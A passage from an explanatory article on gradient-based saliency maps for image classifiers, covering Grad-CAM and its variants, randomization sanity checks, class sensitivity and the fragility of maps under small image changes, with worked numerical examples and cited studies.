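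The map still shows where the evidence is, which the score does not. In the example, a first feature map with a 2 in every cell and an empty second one would also give a score of 2, but the class activation map would be evenly bright instead of having two bright corners. If the evidence were concentrated on a hospital's mark, a developer could see that from the map but not from the probability. Chapagai and colleagues make the same caveat, though in their tests at three sites, adding location to the model's confidence barely improved its value as a warning of errors.

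The identity is exact only for networks with this ending. In a VGG network, the Grad-CAM map does not generally average to the score. But it still comes from the same feature maps and weights as the prediction, so it isn't separate confirmation of the prediction either.

### What the ReLU and the scaling hide

The ReLU removes every place that counts against the class from the heatmap. Suppose the example network has a third feature map, with a 4 in the top right cell and a weight of −3. Its average is 1, so the score falls from 2 to −1, and the probability from about 88% to about 27%. The class activation map now has −12 in the top right cell, but the ReLU turns this into zero, so the heatmap doesn't change. It still shows two bright corners in favour of the class, but not the evidence that outweighed them.

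Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. In their tests, removing it raised the localisation error with one guess from 59.7% to 75.0%. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but an explanation of a prediction should also account for what lowered the score. Localisation error is also a doubtful guide to design. Taking the absolute value of each gradient reduced the error further, to 58.2%, but made the maps look a bit worse. Selvaraju and colleagues also note that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so localisation on ImageNet hardly tests whether a map separates one class from another.

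The Grad-CAM paper also proposes reversing the sign of the gradient and following the same steps to map the places that count against the class, which the standard map leaves out. In the example with three feature maps, only the top right cell would be bright. Showing both maps side by side would prevent the misreading above.

Scaling hides the amount of evidence for a class. Software usually divides the map by its highest value, so the brightest point is 1 and a map with a peak of 0.04 looks the same as one with a peak of 4. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "tiger cat" a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They conclude that Grad-CAM is robust to this kind of manipulation, but the result also means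 that a neat heatmap over a cat is no evidence that the network classified the picture as a cat.

### Where averaging the gradient misleads

When a network ends in pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so step 3 of Grad-CAM loses no information. In other networks, the gradient can vary between cells. For example, a network might learn that haze at the base of the lungs counts towards a diagnosis and the same haze at the top counts against it.

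Suppose such a network has a single 2 × 2 feature map, with a 3 in the top left and bottom right cells and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is 2 in the top left cell, −1 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both corners a value of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the score is a weighted sum of the cells, however, the top left corner contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the bottom right corner contributes 3 × (−1) = −3. The heatmap marks both as equally strong evidence for the class, although one of them lowers the score. If the gradient in the bottom right cell were −2, the average would be zero and the heatmap would be blank, even though both corners affect the score.

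Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that multiplying a whole feature map by one number preserves the relative sizes of its values and either keeps or reverses all of their signs. Their remedy, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. It then adds the results over all feature maps, which gives 6 and −3 in the example. This is gradient times input, applied to a late layer's feature maps instead of the pixels.

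For a network in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, Draelos and Carin prove that these products are exactly the terms the network sums to get the score. Such a network's score is a weighted sum of the cells, so the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight, and the weight times the cell's value is its contribution. With two or more fully connected layers, as in VGG, the proof fails because the ReLUs between them make the score a nonlinear function of the cells. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient method with such a guarantee for every network and layer.

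On photographs, they measured how far each kind of map was from the places the network used. Grad-CAM's distance was never zero. HiResCAM's was zero in every class, but only because they had defined those places by the same calculation. They then asked online workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, the workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. People therefore tended to prefer the less faithful map, which shows the danger of judging maps by how plausible they look. In two CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for diseases of the lung, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

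This fault arises in networks that don't end in pooling, and in any network when a developer applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet end in pooling, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM all give the same map at their last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods.

Saturation also affects Grad-CAM when further layers follow the chosen one, so a feature map that raised the score can get almost no weight. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) criticise Grad-CAM and its common variants for relying on plain gradients. An earlier method, Integrated Grad-CAM, handles saturation as Integrated Gradients does, using a single baseline. Buono and colleagues replace that baseline with samples based on the training data and add smoothing. They report better results than other CAM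 methods on a range of measures, but the map still depends on the choice of baseline, which is now a choice of reference data.

### The coarse grid and the choice of layer

A Grad-CAM map has only one value for each cell of a feature map. VGG's grid is 14 by 14, so each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. CheXNet's grid is 7 by 7, so each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels, or a 5-centimetre square if the X-ray shows an area 35 centimetres wide. Software then enlarges the map by interpolation, which blends smoothly from one cell's value to the next. A single bright cell becomes a soft, round patch whose outline comes from the interpolation and does not follow the edge of anything in the picture.

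A coarse grid affects small and thin objects most. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help train a program that outlines objects, the program missed bicycles, and they suspect that the frames were too thin for a 14 by 14 grid. In another picture, the program outlined people's faces but not their clothes. They suggest that the map marks only the face because it best distinguishes a person from other classes. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers so that its grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The localisation error with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, and they believe the finer grid was the reason.

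Earlier layers have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they produce worse maps. In VGG, the highlighted area strayed further from the cat as they moved to earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps stopped highlighting the right animal once the researchers went back past a layer that shrinks the grid. They attribute this to early layers responding to small local patterns, while the last convolutional layer responds to object parts and still retains information about position. Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map makes this worse. A filter that detects edges responds to both the cat and the dog, so its weight brightens or darkens both together.

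Developers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, but the choice of layer depends on what they want to explain and partly on what looks good. Two people can get different maps for the same network, image and class because they chose different layers. A caption should therefore name the layer, just as a caption for Integrated Gradients should name the baseline.

A cell can also depend on pixels outside the square it covers in the heatmap. After two layers of 3-by-3 filters, each cell depends on a 5-by-5 area of pixels, and every further layer widens that area, so a cell in the last layer of a deep network can depend on a large part of the image. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last layer, not to the pixels. A bright cell over the lung shows that the value computed for that position raised the score, but information from outside the square may have contributed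 to that value. This may be one reason why so many of the 49 cells in Zech and colleagues' network were each enough to identify the hospital.

### What the variants change

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to add the detail that Grad-CAM maps lack. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map of the same image. In a picture of a tiger cat next to a dog, the resulting map for the cat shows its stripes, eyes and pointed ears, and leaves out the dog. They also showed 43 online workers maps made from pictures that contained two kinds of object, and asked them to name the object each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM.

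The improvement comes from Grad-CAM, which selects the region. The fine lines come from guided backpropagation, and Nie and colleagues found that these are mostly a partial copy of the image and hardly depend on the class. The stripes would probably appear wherever Grad-CAM marked the cat's body, even if the network didn't use them to recognise a tiger cat. Draelos and Carin report that Guided Grad-CAM also fails the randomization test. The coarse Grad-CAM map is therefore less misleading about what the network used.

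Grad-CAM turns the gradients into a weight by taking a plain average, while *Grad-CAM++* (2017) takes a weighted average of only the positive gradients. It derives the weighting from higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. *FD-CAM* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM++ explains pictures with several objects better than Grad-CAM does, but warns that the higher-order derivatives may be unstable to compute. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that dropping the negative gradients matters and that the weighting makes no real difference. The paper also found that some programs named "Grad-CAM" already drop the negative gradients. Two programs with that name can therefore produce different maps for the same network and layer.

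*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids noisy and saturated gradients by not using gradients at all. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the places where the feature map is high stay visible. The network then classifies this masked image, and the score for the class becomes the feature map's weight. The network therefore has to run once for every feature map, or 1,024 times for the DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues used. Each feature map still gets only one weight, so Score-CAM cannot show that a pattern raises the class score in one corner and lowers it in another.

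LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, which is the gradient at that cell if positive and zero otherwise (*Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, 2022). According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), this makes LayerCAM usable at early layers, where the grid is finer and Score-CAM does not work, though gradients become noisy in deeper networks.

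The methods give these values for the feature map with a 3 in two corners, where the gradients are 2 and −1:

| Method | What multiplies the feature map | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | The average after dropping negative gradients, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score-CAM | One score *s* from the masked image | 3*s* | 3*s* |
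| LayerCAM | Each cell's gradient, if positive | 6 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | Each cell's gradient | 6 | −3 |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM would produce the same map here after a final ReLU, but they can differ when a layer has several feature maps. If one feature map contributes 6 at a location and another contributes −8, HiResCAM adds them to get −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. LayerCAM discards the −8 and shows 6, so it can highlight a location that lowers the score on balance.

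### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which don't end in convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which doesn't represent any patch. In each block of the network, a step called attention lets every token take in information from all the others. In the standard design, a linear layer then computes the class scores from the class token alone.

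To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, developers arrange the patch tokens by their positions in the image. Chapagai and colleagues used a transformer that divides a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray into a 20 by 20 grid of patches, with 768 numbers per token. The first number from every token forms a 20 by 20 grid that serves as the first feature map, the second number forms the second map, and so on up to the 768th. The remaining steps are the same as before. Chapagai and colleagues took the tokens from just before the attention step of the last block. After that step, the patch tokens no longer affect the class token, so their gradients would all be zero.

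Grad-CAM can still be computed on a transformer's tokens, but much of its justification no longer holds. The class score is no longer the average of a weighted sum of the grids, so the map has no exact relation to the score. A token's position is also a weaker guide to its content, because a token can take in information from the opposite corner of the image in a single block, whereas a cell in a convolutional network gathers information outwards from its own position, layer by layer. The sign of a value is less meaningful too. After a ReLU, a high value in a feature map means that a pattern is present and zero means that it is absent, but token values can be negative, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight brightens a patch.

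The evidence from trained models is mixed. Chapagai and colleagues compared their transformer with a DenseNet trained on the same X-rays. They divided the share of each map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so an even map would get 1. The DenseNet's maps had medians of 1.55 to 1.67, while the transformer's had medians of 0.98 to 1.21, which means they were spread almost evenly over the image. The transformer's maps changed when the researchers scrambled its last layer, so they reflect something the model learned. But on this measure they agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP (correlations of 0.08 to 0.22), which agreed better with each other (0.51 to 0.62). The researchers therefore relied on LIME and SHAP for the transformer. However, agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are correct, and LIME also agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM on the DenseNet,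 where Grad-CAM's relation to the score is exact.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) got a better result for Grad-CAM with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches from each scan, starting with the ones a map marked as most important, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. The average confidence over the whole removal was about 0.34 for Grad-CAM, 0.42 for HiResCAM and 0.51 for patches removed in random order. A lower number means that the patches removed first mattered more to the model. HiResCAM was meant to correct Grad-CAM, but it did worse here. The proof in favour of HiResCAM on some convolutional networks requires a score that is a weighted sum of the cells, and a transformer's score is not a weighted sum of its patch tokens.

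That ranking comes from one model, which classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly, and it depends on how Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches. They got the figures above by blocking the patches inside the attention steps. When they painted the patches black instead, all the methods scored close to random order, with Grad-CAM at 0.347 and random order at 0.355.

When a model combines images with text, its answer depends on the question and the words it has already written, as well as on the picture. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that gradients through the model's image-processing part therefore don't reliably show what caused the answer. They give this as a reason for masking regions of the image instead, but do not test the claim separately.

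## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

A developer can learn something about a network from a saliency map only if a different network would have produced a different map. Some popular methods do not clearly meet this requirement, even though every gradient method uses the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give an example from a contest to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They computed one guided backpropagation map with a trained network and another with a copy whose weights were all random. The two maps are practically indistinguishable, although the second network had learned nothing about bones.

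### The two randomization tests

Both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests compare maps of the same image from two networks of the same design. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer, which computes the class scores, and working down to the layer that receives the pixels. After each step, it computes a new map. A variant randomizes only one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same after they are all randomized cannot depend on what the network learned.

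For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the second network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one contains no information about how images relate to their labels.

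They tested three kinds of network:

- Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they scrambled in 17 blocks.
- A small convolutional network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It classified 99.2% of new digits correctly before the scrambling.
- A network with only fully connected layers, trained on the same two datasets, which classified 98.7% of new digits correctly.

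They ran the label test only on the digits and the clothing.

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using four measures of similarity. The first two are Spearman's rank correlation, computed once with signed values and once with absolute values. It ranks the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images scored close to zero against random noise on all four measures, so a value well above zero means that two maps are similar. Adebayo and colleagues did not set a cut-off for passing.

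### Which methods changed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. In the weight test, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, however many layers the researchers scrambled. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a person would probably have accepted them.

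Grad-CAM's pass is not entirely clear, because on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as guided backpropagation's maps did.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the model's weights had been randomised, and the rank correlation with the original maps remained high when computed on absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

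Both methods multiply by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), which explains the mixed result. Suppose an image has four white pixels with the value 1 and four black ones with the value 0. In a trained network, the gradients at the white pixels are 3, 2, −2 and −3, and after scrambling they are 2, −3, 3 and −2. Gradient times input gives these same values at the white pixels and zero at the black ones, whatever the gradients there. The rank correlation between the two signed maps is 0. With absolute values it is 0.78, because both maps are bright at the white pixels and dark at the black ones. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The image still dominated the result, especially for digits, which are mostly background.

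### Signs and black pixels

The group had made a stronger claim in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that networks with random weights give explanations that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that for their method the similarity resulted from two choices in the analysis.

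One choice was to take absolute values, and the other was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always get a value of zero when the baseline is black. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most of the image, whatever the model's weights are. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

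They repeated the weight test on 50 images of digits. When they compared the absolute values of the maps from before and after scrambling, the correlation stayed near 1. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as they scrambled the output layer. Multiplying the brightness of the pixels by two different sets of random numbers produces two maps with about the same correlation (0.424), so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs of the values, the correlation fell to 0.

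*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the later and longer paper, reports both versions of the correlation, so the two sides now disagree mainly about which numbers matter. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, but they accept that people look at the pictures rather than the underlying numbers. The warning therefore applies in full to anyone who looks at a heatmap of absolute values, and much less to a program that uses the signed attributions. Sundararajan and Taly also say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

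Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input by leaving that step out. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after scrambling, and the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer on. They then ran the weight test on the language model BERT, which they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its Integrated Gradients maps changed when the weights did, with or without the multiplication.

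They give two reasons for the difference. First, a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible structure like the outline of a bird. Second, they add up the attributions over the whole list to get one value per word, so positive and negative attributions cancel out. Part of the difference may also come from the similarity measures. For text they used cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, and on images the signed rank correlation also fell to about zero after the first step. The experiments were also small, with ten examples. Still, they are a reason to retest a method on text rather than assume that findings from photographs apply.

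### Edge detectors and copies of the image

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least in the tests. An object's edges lie on the object, so a reader who expects the network to have used the object will easily mistake the edges for an explanation.

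A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights whose ReLUs are on in the surrounding 3 by 3 area. In an even part of the image, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, and the gradient changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. This map is the plain gradient, which depends on the weights, so visible edges do not prove that a method ignores them.

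Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation partly restores the input image, provided each filter covers only a small patch. They calculate that about a thousand filters, even with random weights, are enough to closely restore patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels. Their experiments fit this theory. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with a random convolutional network but only noise with a random fully connected one. Even a fully connected layer with 70,000 units gave a less clear picture than 64 convolutional filters.

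Nie and colleagues also scrambled parts of a trained VGG network. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but made the fully connected layers random, the guided backpropagation map was almost the same as with the fully trained network. When they made every layer random, the map contained all the fine detail of the photograph, including background that the trained network filters out. In this network, then, the map depended on the patterns that the convolutional layers had learned to detect, but hardly at all on how the later layers used those patterns to classify the image. Adebayo and colleagues' claim that such methods are independent of the model is therefore too strong, but the map is still little help to a developer who wants to know why the network classified an image as a husky.

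### The choice of task

A map may also stay the same because of the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network will respond to it as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the two networks' maps could then agree even if the method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

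Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a certain group of classes. It was right for about 77% of new pairs.

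In each task, guided backpropagation maps from the trained network differed clearly from those of a random one. In the example where the espresso photograph determined the label, the trained network's map marked only that photograph, while the random network's map marked both. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test is no reason to prefer the plain gradient and may be too weak a condition to separate the methods.

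Their evidence is mainly example maps from two methods, which they judged by eye. This is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation can never reflect what a network has learned. The practical problem remains, because most people who use these maps apply them to ordinary photographs or X-rays, for which the map from an untrained network can look just as good.

### Why a bigger change is not a better score

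Some researchers have used the weight test to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that this ranking conflicts with the results of another kind of test. They blurred the 30 patches of each image that a map marked as most important, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in this test, but it did worse than all three in the weight test.

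They give two explanations, the first of which is noise. SSIM depends on how much two maps vary together, and unrelated noise does not, so a method that returned pure noise would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, and the score doesn't show how much of the change comes from the weights and how much from the noise. Grad-CAM may also have kept such a high SSIM because its maps are smooth.

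The second is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so the map would be expected to stay similar.

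Large values in the last unscrambled layer also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights. If half of its inputs are at least five times as large as the other half, and the large inputs raise its output, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most about 6%. A place with strong activity will therefore usually stay bright in the map, even though the weights above it are random.

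These are good reasons not to treat a lower similarity as a sign of a better explanation. But the argument about intact lower layers does not apply to the X-ray of a child's bones, where all the weights were random. The blurring test is not neutral either. Binder and colleagues admit that it produces unnatural images. A map of an object's edges could also do well in it with almost any trained network, because blurring the only object in a photograph tends to lower the network's score. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether scrambling affects the map, not to choose between methods that pass.

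### What passing and failing still show

When a method fails the test, its maps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing, at least for that network, kind of image and way of displaying the map. Developers therefore cannot use those maps to find out what the network learned. The failure may come from the method's rules, from multiplying by the input or from using images with only one object, and it may disappear when one of these changes. The test needs only a copy of the network with random weights, so developers can run it on their own model and images instead of relying on published results.

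Passing the weight test shows much less than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and printed the resulting noise would pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes classes compete in gradient times input. This makes the maps much more sensitive to scrambled weights, but that sensitivity alone does not make them more faithful. The chest X-ray maps that Chapagai and colleagues tested in 2026 passed the weight test but did little to flag the model's errors.

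Researchers still read too much into a passed randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal when the model's weights were randomized, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they mark the right regions.

### Does the map depend on the class?

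A map can depend on the weights and still look the same for every class. The best-known illustration is Rudin's pair of maps of one dog, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". These are attention maps from a single photograph, so they are weak evidence of how often gradient maps have this fault. Rudin also warns more generally that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class. If the maps for the other classes were identical, the reader would not know, and the map would look just as convincing for a model that was always wrong.

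Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured the problem for class activation methods. For each image, they made one map for the network's top predicted class and another for the runner-up. They kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and counted how many appeared in both. Unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels, and identical maps all of them. Under their lenient standard, a method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50%. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet images per network and used only those it classified correctly.

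The table gives the p-values. A value below 0.05 is a pass, and a value of 1 means the overlaps tended to be clearly above 50%. Ablation-CAM, the only new method here, weights each feature map by how much the score falls when the program removes that map.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolutional layer | DenseNet, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
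| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and only at one of two layers. Williamson and colleagues attribute the pass to that layer's active feature maps, which are few (fewer than 20 per class on average) but differ from class to class. A less flattering explanation is that a saliency map made from this layer can differ between classes and still omit most of the evidence. In the standard DenseNet-201, the layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps from which the network computes its class scores. Grad-CAM failed at the normalisation layer, which includes all 1,920.

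The paper proposes a method called CASE, which removes what a class has in common with its rivals. CASE averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one, then subtracts from the chosen class's gradient the part that points in the same direction as this average. For example, suppose the gradient for "husky" is 3 for a feature map that detects fur and 1 for one that detects a husky's face markings, and the average for the rival breeds is 2 and 0. CASE subtracts the whole 3 and keeps the 1, so the saliency map shows only the face markings. Otherwise, the procedure resembles Grad-CAM.

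The extra class sensitivity did not make the marked pixels more important to the prediction. When Williamson and colleagues removed the pixels in the brightest 5% of each map, the network's confidence in its answer fell by an average of 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM on ResNet, and by 0.132 for CASE and 0.133 for Grad-CAM on VGG. Neither difference is significant. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) produced significantly larger drops than CASE, although both had failed the overlap test on that network.

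A large overlap between the maps for the top class and the runner-up is not necessarily an error. The runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, and the network may use the same head and fur as evidence for both. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly which places raise each score, so if the two maps overlap there, the same places raise both scores. The map then correctly shows the evidence for "husky" but is little help in explaining why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", which is the question CASE addresses. A developer can check for this by making a second map for the runner-up. If the two maps look alike, the first does not explain why the network preferred one class to the other.

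## Can the map change when the prediction does not?

A saliency map should change when the network changes. It should also stay much the same when two images look alike and the network classifies them alike. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, calls this stability crucial for any explanation method. Many gradient maps lack it. Their highlights can move when the image changes invisibly or when the developer encodes the images differently, even though the prediction stays the same.

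### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imperceptibly altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. They compared each photograph's saliency maps from before and after the change, using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Their measures of similarity included Spearman's rank correlation and the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that both maps had in common.

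Random noise alone changed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the maps from before and after shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels, for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%, so the noise removed much of the agreement, but not all of it. This measure is strict, because a bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as a miss. They note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so a person looking at them would often still see the same region highlighted.

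Changes designed to alter the map disrupted it much more. In one example, the network correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the change, but the highlighted area in all three methods' maps moved from the truck to a cloud above it. None of the changes in the experiment altered the predicted label, and the network's confidence stayed about the same. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

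Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that someone can even choose the new map. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched the map for a photograph of a cat. They repeated this with 100 random images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The network's (VGG-16) label never changed, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

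The result for guided backpropagation is surprising because Nie and colleagues found that its map barely changed when they altered an image of a panda to fool the network. But they designed their alteration to change the label, while this one was designed to change the map, and a method that withstands the first kind may still fail under the second. Neither Ghorbani's group nor Dombrowski's tested Grad-CAM, whose averaged gradients might be steadier.

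### Why the gradient can turn while the score stays still

A network with two pixels is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the score is the brightness of the brighter pixel:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = max(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map marks only the first pixel. At (0.50, 0.51) the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the map marks only the second. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem. Its attributions change from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), and both add up to the score.

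Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Images with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the contour keeps the score the same, but the gradient changes direction wherever the contour bends. In the example, the contour for a score of 0.51 is two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and the two images lie on either side of the corner. ReLU networks have contours made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so a tiny step across an edge can change the gradient's direction by a large angle.

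For networks without such edges, they prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn:

change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

Two images that look identical can have very different maps because the distance between them along the surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance.

Ghorbani's group gives a similar account using second derivatives, the rates at which the gradient changes. A small change δ to the image changes the score by about the gradient times δ, and the gradient by about *H*δ, where *H* is the table of second derivatives. A change perpendicular to the gradient barely affects the score but can still change the gradient a lot.

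They also blame the number of pixels. For a network with a single unit, *S* = *g*(*w* · *x*), changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight moves *w* · *x* by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If all the weights are equal and *w* has length 1, this comes to 55ε for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 388ε for one of 224 by 224. This fits their finding that maps of small CIFAR-10 pictures were more stable than maps of ImageNet photographs, although the two networks also differed. However, the gradient of a single-unit network is always a multiple of *w*, so the whole map gets stronger or weaker and looks the same after rescaling. The bright region can move only if the network has at least two units that respond to different parts of the image, as in the example with max(*a*, *b*).

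Ghorbani and colleagues stress that these results don't mean the methods are broken, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images and the network itself reacts differently to them. That defence is enough for a reader who wants to know about sensitivity, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, since the map for a second scan of the same patient, with slightly different noise, could highlight a different place. Developers can check for this by making maps of several noisy copies of an image and seeing whether the highlighted region stays in place.

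### The same picture in different numbers

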